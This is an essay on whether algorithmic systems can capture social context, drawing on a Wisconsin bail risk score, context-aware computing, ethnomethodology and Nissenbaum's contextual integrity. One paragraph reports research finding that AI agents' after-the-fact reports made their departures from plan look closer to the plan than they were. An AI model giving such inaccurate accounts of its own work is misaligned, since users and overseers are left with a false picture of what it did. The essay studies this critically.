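# Whether algorithmic systems can capture the social context of the settings they act in

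## What it would mean for an algorithm to capture a social context

Courts use software to estimate which defendants will miss their hearings, welfare offices use it to screen claims, and a growing number of people let it answer their email. Such an algorithmic system consists of a model (a procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction or other output), the model's inputs and outputs, and the routine by which people use the outputs. It operates in a setting, such as one court or one mailbox. The social context of that setting is the roles, activities, norms, values and institutions that give an action its meaning there. For example, missing an appointment is a nuisance at a barber's but grounds for arrest in a criminal court. Much of a context consists of social norms, which are shared expectations about which behaviour is appropriate for whom in a given situation. In court,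 it is appropriate for a prosecutor to argue for bail, but not for the clerk who calls the case.

Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic systems can capture social context, partly because people use "capture" to mean several different things. A bail hearing illustrates the differences.

### A risk score at a bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who are still in jail after an arrest go before a judicial officer called a commissioner. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe what they saw there: each hearing typically took three to seven minutes, and the commissioner got through 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. The main choice is between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019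 the commissioner had, in a random half of the cases, a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This is a risk score whose development the philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. (APPR, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, helps courts to adopt the score.)

The PSA gives a defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and adds a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. The failure-to-appear score uses only four, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*: whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, whether the person has any earlier conviction, whether they missed court in the past two years, and whether they missed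 court before that.

The PSA's inputs do not include the reasons for those earlier absences. Currin's *Failure to Appear in Court* (2026), a review for Dane County, collects research on them. In one survey, the Crime and Justice Institute questioned 432 people in Kentucky and Utah whom police had arrested for missing court. The two most common explanations were forgetting the date and not knowing about it, followed by lack of transport and not understanding the process. Deliberate avoidance came last, though people facing serious charges reported it more often. People with a warrant against them have a motive to say they forgot, so the survey may understate evasion. But The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Improve Court Participation* (2024) also gives forgetting as the top reason in a poll. Currin recounts the case of a homeless man in Illinois who missed court because his shelter required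 him to stay at a public library until 2:30 in the afternoon or risk losing his bed for the night. If the court responded with a warrant, the PSA would count his absence the same as that of a man who had fled the state.

The commissioner hears more than the printout contains. A public defender's assistant tries to interview each new arrestee in the morning and notes how long the person has lived in the county, whether they have family there and whether they have a job. The defence lawyer brings these up at the hearing. The commissioner may also disregard the recommendation that comes with the scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,891 decisions with the recommendations and found that they differed in about 30% of cases when the commissioner had no printout and about 25% when the commissioner had one. *Fairness and Abstraction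 in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that such departures can also mean a score no longer delivers the fairness promised for it. One Dane County judge who consulted the printouts at later bail reviews paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the PSA calculated it.

The purpose of bail is also part of the social context. During the trial, Wisconsin law allowed a court to set money bail only at the amount necessary to assure the defendant's appearance, yet the PSA-based recommendation combined all three scores, two of which concern new arrests. Under the Wisconsin Legislature's *Bail and Other Conditions of Release*, a court may now also consider the protection of the community when the charge is a violent crime. The PSA has kept the same nine factors since the law changed.

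### How a model comes out of data

To build a predictive model, a developer decides which outcome to predict and finds many past cases in which someone recorded it. The recorded outcome is the label. The developer then picks the inputs and searches for the rule that predicts the labels from them with the least error. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, Arnold Ventures started the PSA from 746,525 cases in more than 300 jurisdictions, tested hundreds of possible factors and kept nine. Each factor is given points based on how strongly it correlated with the outcome in those cases, and the total is converted to the 1-to-6 scale.

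In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) think the points come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and are rounded for easy adding. They report that studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, found a discriminating power between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The instruments therefore have real predictive power but leave plenty of room for error.

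The same review uses simple notation to show what the model is missing. If X is the recorded facts, the model's prediction is f(X), a function of those facts alone. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that never enters the record, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's own tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. So a judge has access to more of the context than the model does, but some of that context should make no difference to the prediction. Whether the judge predicts better depends on whether U helps more than ε hurts, which is an empirical question.

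Labels pose a separate problem because they are often proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. The court cares whether a defendant will return to face the charge. The PSA's label is narrower. It counts a missed pretrial hearing only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar, so it records the court's behaviour as well as the defendant's. Currin describes a woman without a driving licence who relied on her parents for lifts and offered to be in court by three o'clock. The judge said that was not soon enough and issued a warrant. A more patient judge could have waited, and the PSA would then not have counted a failure to appear.

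A model can also run into difficulty when it is moved to a new setting, because of distribution shift, a difference between the statistical pattern of the training data and that of the place of use. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) guards against one form of it by restricting the PSA to the group it was developed for, adults who have been booked into jail and whose cases are pending. This restriction does not address differences between courts. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, a study of four Arizona counties, found that both the jurisdiction and the PSA score affected the likelihood of a missed hearing. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) excludes geography from the inputs by design, so the score cannot adjust for the jurisdiction. The pattern can also change over time. Dane County began offering text-message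 reminders in April 2017, several years after the researchers had finished the PSA, and a past absence may predict less once the court sends reminders.

Distribution shift is only part of the problem, though. Statistical methods for transferring a model between settings represent context only as a change in how inputs and labels are distributed, and Selbst and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much of how settings differ. The change in Wisconsin's bail law, for example, could leave the data exactly the same and still change which predictions a court may properly act on.

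Unlike the PSA, a language model learns from an enormous body of writing. A developer trains it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, so the label at each step is whatever came next. The writing includes statutes, etiquette columns and complaints about judges, so the model can learn a lot about norms that no developer selected as an input. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, gets it to follow instructions. Users can also describe their setting to it in ordinary words, whereas changing the PSA requires a new formula. A language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages or using applications, is an AI agent.

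### What "capture" can mean

When people say an algorithm captures a social context, they sometimes mean that it holds correct information about the setting's norms, such as what bail is for in Wisconsin. They may instead mean that it acts in keeping with those norms, whether or not it could state them. Or they may mean that it serves the purposes of the institution that uses it. For a bail court, those purposes would be to ensure that defendants return to court, the public is safe and nobody is jailed needlessly. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the evidence from Dane County shows unusually well why they should be kept separate.

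Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the court's cases to Llama3, an openly available language model from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, releasing the arrestee if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high and setting cash bail if the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime was too high. Along with these competing aims, the model received the PSA's inputs for each person. It still chose cash bail much more often than the human judge for people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and it was not significantly better at identifying those who would not. Stating the norm against needless detention was not enough to produce decisions that respected it. Newer models are far more capable and might well do better. But the instructions named new crime as a reason for cash bail, which Wisconsin law did not accept when these cases came to court, so even a model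 that followed them perfectly would have applied the wrong norm.

The PSA printout itself fitted into the court rather well, apart from that same mixing of purposes. It was advisory, both lawyers received it, and the commissioner still made the decision. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which reports the trial's final results, found that the printout moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. There was no statistically significant difference between the trial's two groups in missed hearings, new arrests, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

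Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the score separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail did not deter people from missing court. By their estimate, only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they got. This is not very surprising if people miss court mainly because they forget, since a cash deposit does little to help them remember. Even a much better prediction would have informed a decision that had little effect on the outcome.

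A system can also serve an institution's purpose with almost no information about its norms. In New York City, researchers redesigned the court summons form and sent people text messages about their court dates. Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* reports that the new form reduced missed dates by 13% and the messages reduced them by 21%. The reminder software needed only a phone number, a date and a well-worded message, because the researchers had already worked to understand the context by asking why people don't turn up. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue more generally that bringing a prediction into an institution changes its policy, and that evaluations should examine the effect on decisions and outcomes.

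### Where the argument comes from

The dispute is older than risk scores. Selbst and colleagues place themselves in the tradition of Lucy Suchman, Harry Collins, Phil Agre and Diana Forsythe, who criticised the previous wave of AI research in the 1990s, arguing that the habits of computer science defeated the field's own social goals. In the same decade, engineers working on context-aware computing tried to make devices respond to features of their surroundings, such as the user's location. Fairness researchers took up the question in the 2010s, when ProPublica journalists and the company behind COMPAS, another criminal risk score, disagreed over which statistical measure of fairness the score should meet. The dispute has widened again with language-model agents, because one product can be used in thousands of workplaces and mailboxes that its developer never studied.

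Four views have come out of this history. The first is that context is information designers can encode, though critics reply that people produce context together as they act. The second, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in her work on privacy, divides social life into spheres such as medicine and education, each with its own roles, norms and purposes. The third is that the most important context is the institution around the model, including the staff who use its output and the procedures they follow. The fourth is that some decisions are better made under fixed rules that deliberately leave context out.

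## Context as information to encode, or as something people produce together

The view that context is information for designers to encode grew out of the practical problem that a portable computer goes with its owner into meetings, libraries and kitchens, where different functions are useful. *Context-Aware Computing Applications* (Schilit, Adams and Want, 1994) describes software for the PARCTAB, a palm-sized computer that regularly sent out an infrared signal so that the network had a record of which room it was in. The paper names three important aspects of context: "where you are, who you are with, and what resources are nearby". It also mentions noise, lighting and the social situation, such as whether the person next to you is your manager. The software follows if-then rules. One rule played the sound of a rooster whenever anyone made coffee, which worked because the coffee maker had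 a location badge attached.

A list like this doesn't settle whether some further fact belongs on it. Dey (2001), in *Understanding and Using Context*, proposes that a fact counts as context if it helps to describe the situation of an "entity", meaning any person, place or object that matters to the interaction between a user and an application. On an indoor tour with an electronic guide, the presence of companions is context because it may affect which sites the visitor wants to see, but the weather is not. Dey and Abowd (2000), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, leave these judgements to the designer, who has usually studied the situation for longer than users have and can spare them the tedium of specifying everything. In one of their examples, a person adds up a list of weights in a spreadsheet. The user's country is context because it determines whether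 the total should appear in pounds or kilograms, but the presence of other people in the room is not.

The best argument for treating context as information to encode is that any particular gap looks fixable. A critic has to name the context a system missed, and a designer can then usually find a way to record it. The PSA has no input for whether a court sends text reminders, for example, but a developer could collect that fact and estimate how much it matters.

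### Correcting a model for a new place

Adding an input requires past cases in which someone recorded both the new fact and the outcome, and a new setting often has none. Domain adaptation is a family of statistical methods for this situation. The source distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each combination of inputs X and label Y in the place that supplied the training data, and the target distribution Q(X,Y) gives the same for the place of use. In the usual problem, the developer has labelled cases from the source but only inputs from the target, and wants Q(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs in the new place. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, explains that finding it is not feasible without some assumption about how P and Q differ. The target inputs could have the same distribution whatever their labels were.

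A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the inputs stays the same, so Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). In one imaginary court, 20% of defendants have missed court before, and 30% of these miss their next hearing, compared with 10% of everyone else. In a second court, half of the defendants have missed court before. To adapt the first court's data to the second, a developer weights each training case by Q(X)/P(X), which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for people with an earlier absence and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for people without one. Using the weighted data, the developer predicts that 20% of defendants in the second court will miss a hearing, up from 14% in the first. This prediction is correct only if the 30% and 10% rates also hold in the second court. If that court sends reminders and its rates are really 15% and 5%, the true figure is 10%, and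 the developer could not detect the error from the defendants' records.

Label shift is the reverse assumption. The labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). Suppose that 80% of people with a certain infection cough, and 10% of people without it. If 31% of the patients at a new clinic cough, the infected share q solves 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31, so the developer can estimate that 30% are infected without testing anyone. But if dusty air at the new clinic makes more healthy people cough, this estimate will be too high. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) links the choice of assumption to causes. Covariate shift assumes that the inputs cause the label, while label shift assumes that the label causes the inputs, as an infection causes a cough.

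Tasche works with a broader assumption, factorizable joint shift, which allows both kinds of change at once. The ratio of Q to P must equal h(X)g(Y), where h depends only on the inputs and g only on the label. Because this assumption is broader, a developer who knows only the new inputs can't find a unique answer without further constraints. Tasche also assumes that anything that can happen in the target has some probability of happening in the source. If the old court never held hearings by video, a developer can't learn how video hearings affect attendance in the new court by reweighting the old court's cases.

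All these methods describe a new setting as a change in a joint distribution, a description that Selbst and colleagues consider too thin. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online guide to the problem, gives two examples. A chatbot with snarky replies may amuse people on a gaming platform but offend people on a loan application website. People also expect different things of a good manager than they did in the 1960s, so a model trained on annual reviews from that decade would probably predict poorly today.

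A statistician can reply that both examples are changes in Q(Y|X), since the same chatbot reply or the same manager now gets a different rating. This is concept shift, which, according to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), can occur when the definition of a class depends on a frame of reference. The notation can represent the change but not the reason for it. If the inputs don't record how well managers listen, the numbers might be identical whether ratings fell because managers started listening less or because companies started caring about it more. Only in the second case do the old labels no longer mean what the company now wants. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods, observes that adaptation techniques typically deal with label sets that differ, rather than with one label that takes on a new meaning.

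The objection therefore succeeds against corrections that use only unlabelled data. It is weaker against a developer who visits the new setting, asks people there what the label means to them and collects new cases. That developer may end up with an excellent model, but the statistics become useful only after people in the setting have explained what changed.

### Describing the setting to a language model

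With a language model, much of that explanation can go straight into the input. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, present current work on language models as a continuation of Dey's, and they turn Dey's definition into a formula:

C = ⋃ Char(e), for every e in E_rel

Here E_rel is the set of relevant entities and Char(e) is the information that characterises entity e, so the context C is all of this information combined. When someone asks Google's Gemini on the command line to search for documentation, the entities include the user, the current folder, the available search tools and any memory of earlier sessions. Context engineering means collecting, storing and selecting such information so that the model can do its task. For example, a developer may write standing instructions, connect documents the model can search, or record a user's preferences.

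This is a large advance on the PARCTAB, whose designers needed a separate rule for each circumstance. An office manager can now write that clients visit on Fridays and that nobody should discuss salaries in front of them, and a language model can apply this to cases the manager never thought of. Hua and colleagues describe the work as reducing entropy, by which they mean roughly the uncertainty about what someone intends. People use shared knowledge and emotional cues to fill the gaps in each other's remarks, but designers have had to fill them in advance for machines. Designers have less of this work to do as machines become more intelligent. Hua and colleagues expect future systems to take in social cues and emotional states much as people do.

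Their formula still begins with a set of relevant entities, however, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

### Dourish's four assumptions

The computer scientist Paul Dourish had criticized this step two decades earlier. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), he identifies four assumptions behind definitions like Schilit's and Dey's and counters each with his own claim.

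| Question | Context as information | Context as interaction |
|---|---|---|
| What is context? | Information that software can store like any other | A relation: something is or isn't relevant to a particular activity |
| Can designers define its scope in advance? | Yes, for a given application | No, the scope changes as people act |
| Is it stable? | The same elements matter every time the activity takes place | What matters is particular to each occasion |
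| Is it separable from activity? | Yes, activity happens inside a context that designers can describe on its own | No, the activity produces the context and keeps it going |

Dourish considers the last row the most important. If people produce context by acting, a longer list of facts doesn't help a designer capture it, because context isn't a set of facts. Dourish gives the same answer to the argument that every gap is fixable. A designer can record a missing fact once a critic has named it, but somebody first had to notice that it mattered.

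Proponents of context-aware computing thought their approach agreed with that of the social scientists. Mark Weiser, whose idea of ubiquitous computing was to build computers into everyday surroundings, cited anthropological studies of work, including Lucy Suchman's, as an inspiration. Dourish considers this a misreading, because Suchman's criticism applied to any model, however detailed, that treats social action as separate from the people who interpret it.

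Dourish recommends that designers build software that shows people its own state and lets them work out what it means for them. On a laptop that moves between networks, for example, the software could display the current security arrangements and let the user judge whether they are secure enough for the task. This proposal is modest compared with the criticism that precedes it. It suits a laptop better than a risk score, because the person a risk score describes is usually not the one looking at the screen.

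### Suchman's photocopier and Garfinkel's counsellor

Suchman was writing against the planning model that then dominated AI research, in which an agent searches through possible goals and actions, settles on a sequence and carries it out. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she used experiments in which people operated a photocopier. As Dourish explains in *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* (2001), she found that they improvised from moment to moment, and that a plan was only one of the things they used to decide what to do next. For example, someone who means to copy both sides of a page but gets a blank sheet might stop to look at it, wonder whether the original was upside down, and try again. For a minute or so, what they do depends mostly on the blank sheet, which wasn't part of their plan.

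Suchman drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology founded by Harold Garfinkel. Other sociologists had often explained orderly behaviour by rules and norms that people absorb as they grow up. Garfinkel asked how people make their behaviour understandable to each other on the spot. In one of his experiments, students asked someone they believed was a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The answers were random, but the students heard advice in them, and when two answers contradicted each other, they looked for a way to reconcile them. The students supplied almost all of the conversation's meaning themselves.

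Ethnomethodologists accept that there are rules, but think a rule settles less than it appears to, because people still have to show one another that it applies here and now. Even "hello" can be a greeting, a question, a rebuff or a joke, depending on who says it, when and how. If that is right, a complete list of a court's norms would still leave open what a speaker was doing with any particular remark in the courtroom.

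### One conversation in two accounts

Dourish gives the example of two people discussing a book they have read. One of them might say that the place is too public and suggest moving. To add some detail to his example, suppose that they are in a staff canteen and that the book's author used to work with them.

On the first account, the canteen is part of the context from the start. A context-aware phone has stored the location, the time, who is present and perhaps the noise level. The conversation is the activity, and the phone may use these facts to support it, for example by silencing the ringer. When one of the two says the canteen is too public, none of these values changes. A designer who had foreseen the problem could add a rule that suggests a private room whenever people talk in a public place, but almost every conversation in the canteen would trigger it.

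On Dourish's account, the canteen was just where they happened to be until the remark made it the topic. The remark also turns their chat about a book, in retrospect, into a conversation that other people shouldn't overhear. But one speaker can't make this change alone. If the other stands up or starts whispering, the two have agreed that the talk is confidential. If the other laughs and says that everyone here has already read the book, the canteen may go back to being just where they are.

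Dey and Abowd's spreadsheet example can be reversed in the same way. If the spreadsheet lists the weights of hospital patients, the other people in the room become relevant as soon as one of them glances at the screen.

The canteen also shows where Dourish's account is too strong. If the author's brother is sitting at the next table, the place is too public whatever the two colleagues agree, and a sensor that detected this would be useful to them. Chalmers (2004), in *A Historical View of Context*, makes a related criticism. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, he argues that ethnomethodology concentrates on the people present from moment to moment and tends to underestimate the influence of absent people and past events. The two colleagues, for example, made sense of each other using confidentiality rules that their employer had already set.

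Chalmers also rejects the idea that users alone give a system its meaning. Any program has finite storage and a fixed way of representing things, so its designers have to simplify people's activity and can choose only how. Chalmers's group in Glasgow built George Square, a guide for pairs of tourists exploring the city together. It logged the places they went, the photographs they took and the web pages they opened, searched earlier visitors' logs for similar stretches of activity, and recommended what those visitors had gone on to see. Each tourist could also see the other's recommendations, so the pair could compare and discuss them. The logs were information in Dey's sense, but the tourists still decided between themselves how to interpret it. This middle position seems more defensible than either extreme, because recorded facts can be part of a context without determining what the context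 is.

### How far language models escape the objection

Dourish was criticising systems with fixed variables and rules, and a language model has neither in the same sense. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) describes the mechanism, called attention. As the model processes a text, it weighs the relevance of every word to every other word, however far apart they are, and each new remark becomes part of what it weighs. Suppose a user asks a model to help plan a book discussion in a café, and mentions ten messages later that the author's family owns the café. The location had been incidental, but now it is the main problem. The model can use this information immediately, even though no designer defined a variable for it.

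Sterken and Kirkpatrick use two ideas from the philosophy of language to describe what a competent speaker must track. Robert Stalnaker's common ground is what the participants presume they share. David Lewis's conversational scoreboard is a running record of the moves so far, what "he" or "there" now refers to, and which moves are allowed. In their example, Alice says she saw John at the library, and Bob answers that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam. Alice then explains that John was reading a novel. Her reply corrects an assumption that Bob had tacitly added to the common ground, and both can continue from the corrected version. Current language models follow exchanges of this kind without difficulty.

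This answers Dourish's claim that nobody can define the scope of context in advance, at least as an objection to building such systems, because building them doesn't require that definition. It also largely answers his claim about stability, since the same model can treat the location as irrelevant in one conversation and decisive in the next. How accurately models judge a setting's norms is a separate, empirical question.

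Sterken and Kirkpatrick are less optimistic. They argue that static prompts are a poor substitute for a context that speakers build together, and that long conversations can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Their argument is theoretical, and its second part weakens as windows grow and models gain searchable memories. They also point out that a common remedy for a full window, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, may leave out subtle clues. This problem is harder to engineer away, because whoever or whatever writes the summary has to judge what is relevant before the rest of the conversation has shown it. Dourish thought nobody could make that judgement in advance.

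Attention only partly answers the claim that context is a relation rather than a form of information. It treats relevance as a relation by weighting each word according to the words around it, but something must enter the model as data before it can have any weight. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* uses "co-text" for the numerical relationships between one part of a text and the other parts, and distinguishes it from context in the broad sense, which includes the world in which people live. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, similarly reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. In the canteen, a worried look at the next table might have served the same purpose as the spoken remark, and a model with only a transcript would have missed it, though a model with a camera might not. Because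 this limit changes as developers add new kinds of input, it would be unwise to rest the whole objection on it.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents also act as Suchman described. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what agents planned, what they did and what they reported afterwards. The agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps in their stated plans, and people were no more likely to intervene when they did. Like the people at the photocopier, the agents seem to have used their plans as a resource. Their reports are more troubling, because they were accurate where an agent had kept to its plan but leaned back towards the plan where it had departed from it. Someone who relies on these reports therefore gets a tidier picture than the facts support when the agent has improvised most. The agent may have adapted well to its situation, but it and its user no longer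 have the same understanding of what happened.

Language models do not refute the claim that context arises from the activity and exists only when the parties recognise it together. When a user corrects a model, the model changes course. This looks much like the repair between Alice and Bob, but it may not be mutual recognition. Garfinkel's students felt understood by random answers. Dingemanse's *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* (2026) places language models in a long line of devices, including horoscopes and the early chatbot ELIZA, whose output people have made sense of by their own effort. A user's impression that a model has grasped the situation is therefore weak evidence that it has. Unlike random answers, those of today's models usually do fit the question. The experiment shows only that people can't distinguish the two by whether they feel understood.

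Ethnomethodologists study how people display understanding to each other and make no appeal to hidden mental states, so they are badly placed to argue, as some critics would, that a model can't recognise anything because it has no mind. By their standard, a model that asks for clarification at the right moment, accepts corrections and points out misunderstandings is doing much of what participants do. By the same standard, it still differs from them in accountability. *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* (Making Science Public, 2026) gives an ethnomethodological account in which people who get a meaning wrong can be corrected, lose face or disrupt the interaction. A colleague who talks too loudly in the canteen, for example, has to face the others at work the next day. A model can be corrected, but it has no standing among colleagues to lose, and the embarrassment falls on the person who used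 it.

The people affected may also have no part in the conversation. Before an AI agent answers an email, its user may spend half an hour explaining the situation to it, while the recipient sees only the reply and has had no chance to say which facts mattered. The same would be true in a bail court if the commissioner talked each case through with a language model instead of reading a PSA printout. The model could respond to the commissioner's every remark and revise what it treated as relevant, but the man who missed court because of his shelter's rules would still have to get that fact into a conversation between two other parties.

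## Context as a social sphere with its own roles, norms and purposes

When one of the two colleagues calls the canteen too public, the other understands, because both already know that some things about a former co-worker are not for the whole staff to hear. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, starts from norms of this kind, which exist before any particular conversation and which most people follow without being able to list them. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of its social context. This definition requires an account of what a social context is, and her account matters well beyond privacy.

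### From Walzer's spheres to contexts

Nissenbaum built on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* that a society cannot distribute everything fairly by a single principle. Medical care should go to people who are ill, university places to people who can make good use of them, and yachts to anyone with the money. Walzer called it tyranny when people use an advantage in one sphere to get goods that belong to another, as when a rich defendant buys a verdict, and this worried him more than inequality within a sphere.

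*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applies the same reasoning to information. If each sphere has its own norms for distributing information, an employer who gets applicants' medical records is using power in the sphere of work to take something from the sphere of health. Nissenbaum mainly criticizes public surveillance, which she calls injustice "and even tyranny".

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) credits the idea that society consists of distinct domains to several theorists, with Walzer now only one of them. Nissenbaum leaves open which domains there are, since they may vary by culture and period, but thinks they all have the same kinds of parts. Health care, for example, has roles (physician, patient), activities (examinations, blood tests), types of information (symptoms, diagnoses), and purposes and values, such as curing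 disease and relieving pain. Nissenbaum admits having underemphasized these purposes in the past and now regards them as the essence of a context.

A context in this sense is a social sphere, such as health care, rather than a place. If a guest at a dinner party asks a doctor about a mole, the two of them are briefly in the context of health care, and most people would expect the doctor not to repeat the question to the other guests. The PARCTAB network could have recorded the right room without detecting any of this.

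### The five parameters of a flow

The theory consists of four claims, each building on the one before. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context, or at least doesn't break them. A complete norm has five parts. The norms themselves are open to moral criticism.

People often talk about trading privacy for security or convenience, usually meaning that some information has to flow. Under Nissenbaum's first claim, someone who reports their earnings to the tax office has lost no privacy, so there is nothing to trade. The second claim conflicts with the usual practice of websites, where a company may do almost anything with personal data as long as it notifies users and lets them refuse. Consent can be one condition on a flow, but Nissenbaum denies that it alone determines whether the flow is appropriate.

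The five parts, or parameters, are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient). An analyst describes the people by their roles, such as patient, teacher or friend. Common transmission principles are confidentiality, consent, purchase and legal compulsion.

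If one parameter is missing, there may be no way to judge the flow. "A doctor passed on a patient's test result" could describe good care or a serious breach of confidentiality. Few people would object if the recipient was a specialist treating the patient. Most would object if it was the patient's employer, though even that might be acceptable if the patient had asked the doctor to send it. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, therefore considers an analysis inconclusive if it omits any of the five parameters. As evidence that ordinary people also think this way, Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, in which respondents were sensitive to all five. The results also supported the view that people interpret incomplete descriptions in different ways.

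Comparing the parameters before and after a new technology is introduced can also show what it has changed. People in the street can see a passer-by looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. A street camera therefore changes the transmission principle from reciprocal to one-way, even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by can see what the camera sees. Putting court records online lets a curious neighbour read at home about someone's missed hearing from ten years ago. Officials may argue that the records were always public, but the neighbour once had to go to the courthouse and ask for the file.

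### A counselling record in a school

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu divide the analysis into four steps: describe the flow, find the established norm, check whether the flow breaks it, and judge whether a breach is legitimate. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, point out that studies of how people use computers rarely reach the last step. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make a similar complaint about language model benchmarks.

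In an imaginary case, Joel, who is 15, tells his school counsellor that his parents are separating, that he hardly sleeps and that he has been skipping maths. The counsellor writes this down. If she sends her notes (information type) about Joel (subject) to the school psychologist (recipient) in confidence (transmission principle), she is doing what people expect of a school counsellor.

In the next version of the case, only the recipient changes. The school has bought an AI tutoring system, and the counsellor sends the notes, still in confidence, to the company that runs it, so that the software can slow down Joel's lessons. The analyst needs to know who can read what the system stores, so naming "the tutoring system" as the recipient isn't enough. The readers might include the company's engineers as well as Joel's maths teacher. Pupils expect counselling notes to stay with the people who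 look after them, so this flow breaks the norm. If the counsellor instead sends the company a single line saying that Joel needs extra time this term, only the information type is different, but the breach more or less disappears, because counsellors commonly tell teachers things like this.

If the full notes go to the school's discipline office, which is looking for pupils who skip lessons, the breach is much worse. It is worse still if the tutoring company sends them, because it agreed to keep them confidential. But if a court has ordered the company to hand them over, the transmission principle is different and the flow may well follow an established norm. If the company sends the office only a list of the tutoring sessions Joel missed, that is about as ordinary as a teacher reporting an absence. The subject of the information also matters. If the notes mention a friend who sells cannabis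 at school, that friend never confided in the counsellor, and her promise to Joel doesn't determine what the office may learn about the friend.

A flow of information that breaches a norm is presumed wrong, but the last step of the analysis can overturn that presumption. In the worst version of the case, the company passes the full notes to the discipline office without a court order. The analyst first asks who gains and who loses. The office catches truants sooner and some classes may be fuller, but Joel may be suspended, and his parents may discover that the school has a file on their separation.

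The second level concerns moral and political values, such as fairness and autonomy. The office would be punishing Joel for asking for help, while a classmate who skipped as many lessons but told nobody would go unpunished.

The third level, the most distinctive part of the theory, is the effect on the sphere's purposes. In Nissenbaum's medical example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Similarly, once pupils hear what happened to Joel, they will probably tell the counsellor less, and the school will find it harder to learn why anyone skips lessons. All three levels count against the flow, although the third depends on a prediction about pupils that someone ought to check.

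A sphere's purposes can also justify sharing information against the wishes of the person it is about. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report a communicable disease to public health officials whatever the patient prefers, and a counsellor who learns that a pupil is planning an attack has a similar reason to speak. A school's purpose of helping pupils learn only partly supports the flow from the counsellor to the tutoring company. Slower lessons might help Joel learn, but the single line about extra time would achieve nearly as much.

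The company may not need the counsellor's help, however. Its software might infer from late-night logins and slow answers that Joel is in distress, much as the retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that holding data legitimately entitles them to infer whatever they can from it. She argues that the inferred fact is a different type of information with its own norms. If those norms keep a pupil's distress between him and the counsellor, they still apply when the company can work it out. She concedes that the theory has trouble with the rawest data, because no norm covers something like a mouse click, which doesn't seem to mean anything.

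### Writing the norms as logic

To enforce such norms automatically, a school would have to write them in a form that software can check. Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, did this for some aspects of the theory in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). They used temporal logic, which can express conditions about the past and the future. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes a later version in which agents hold roles and send each other messages containing a type of information about someone. A trace is a history of these actions and of what each agent knew at each point, and the norms determine which traces are acceptable.

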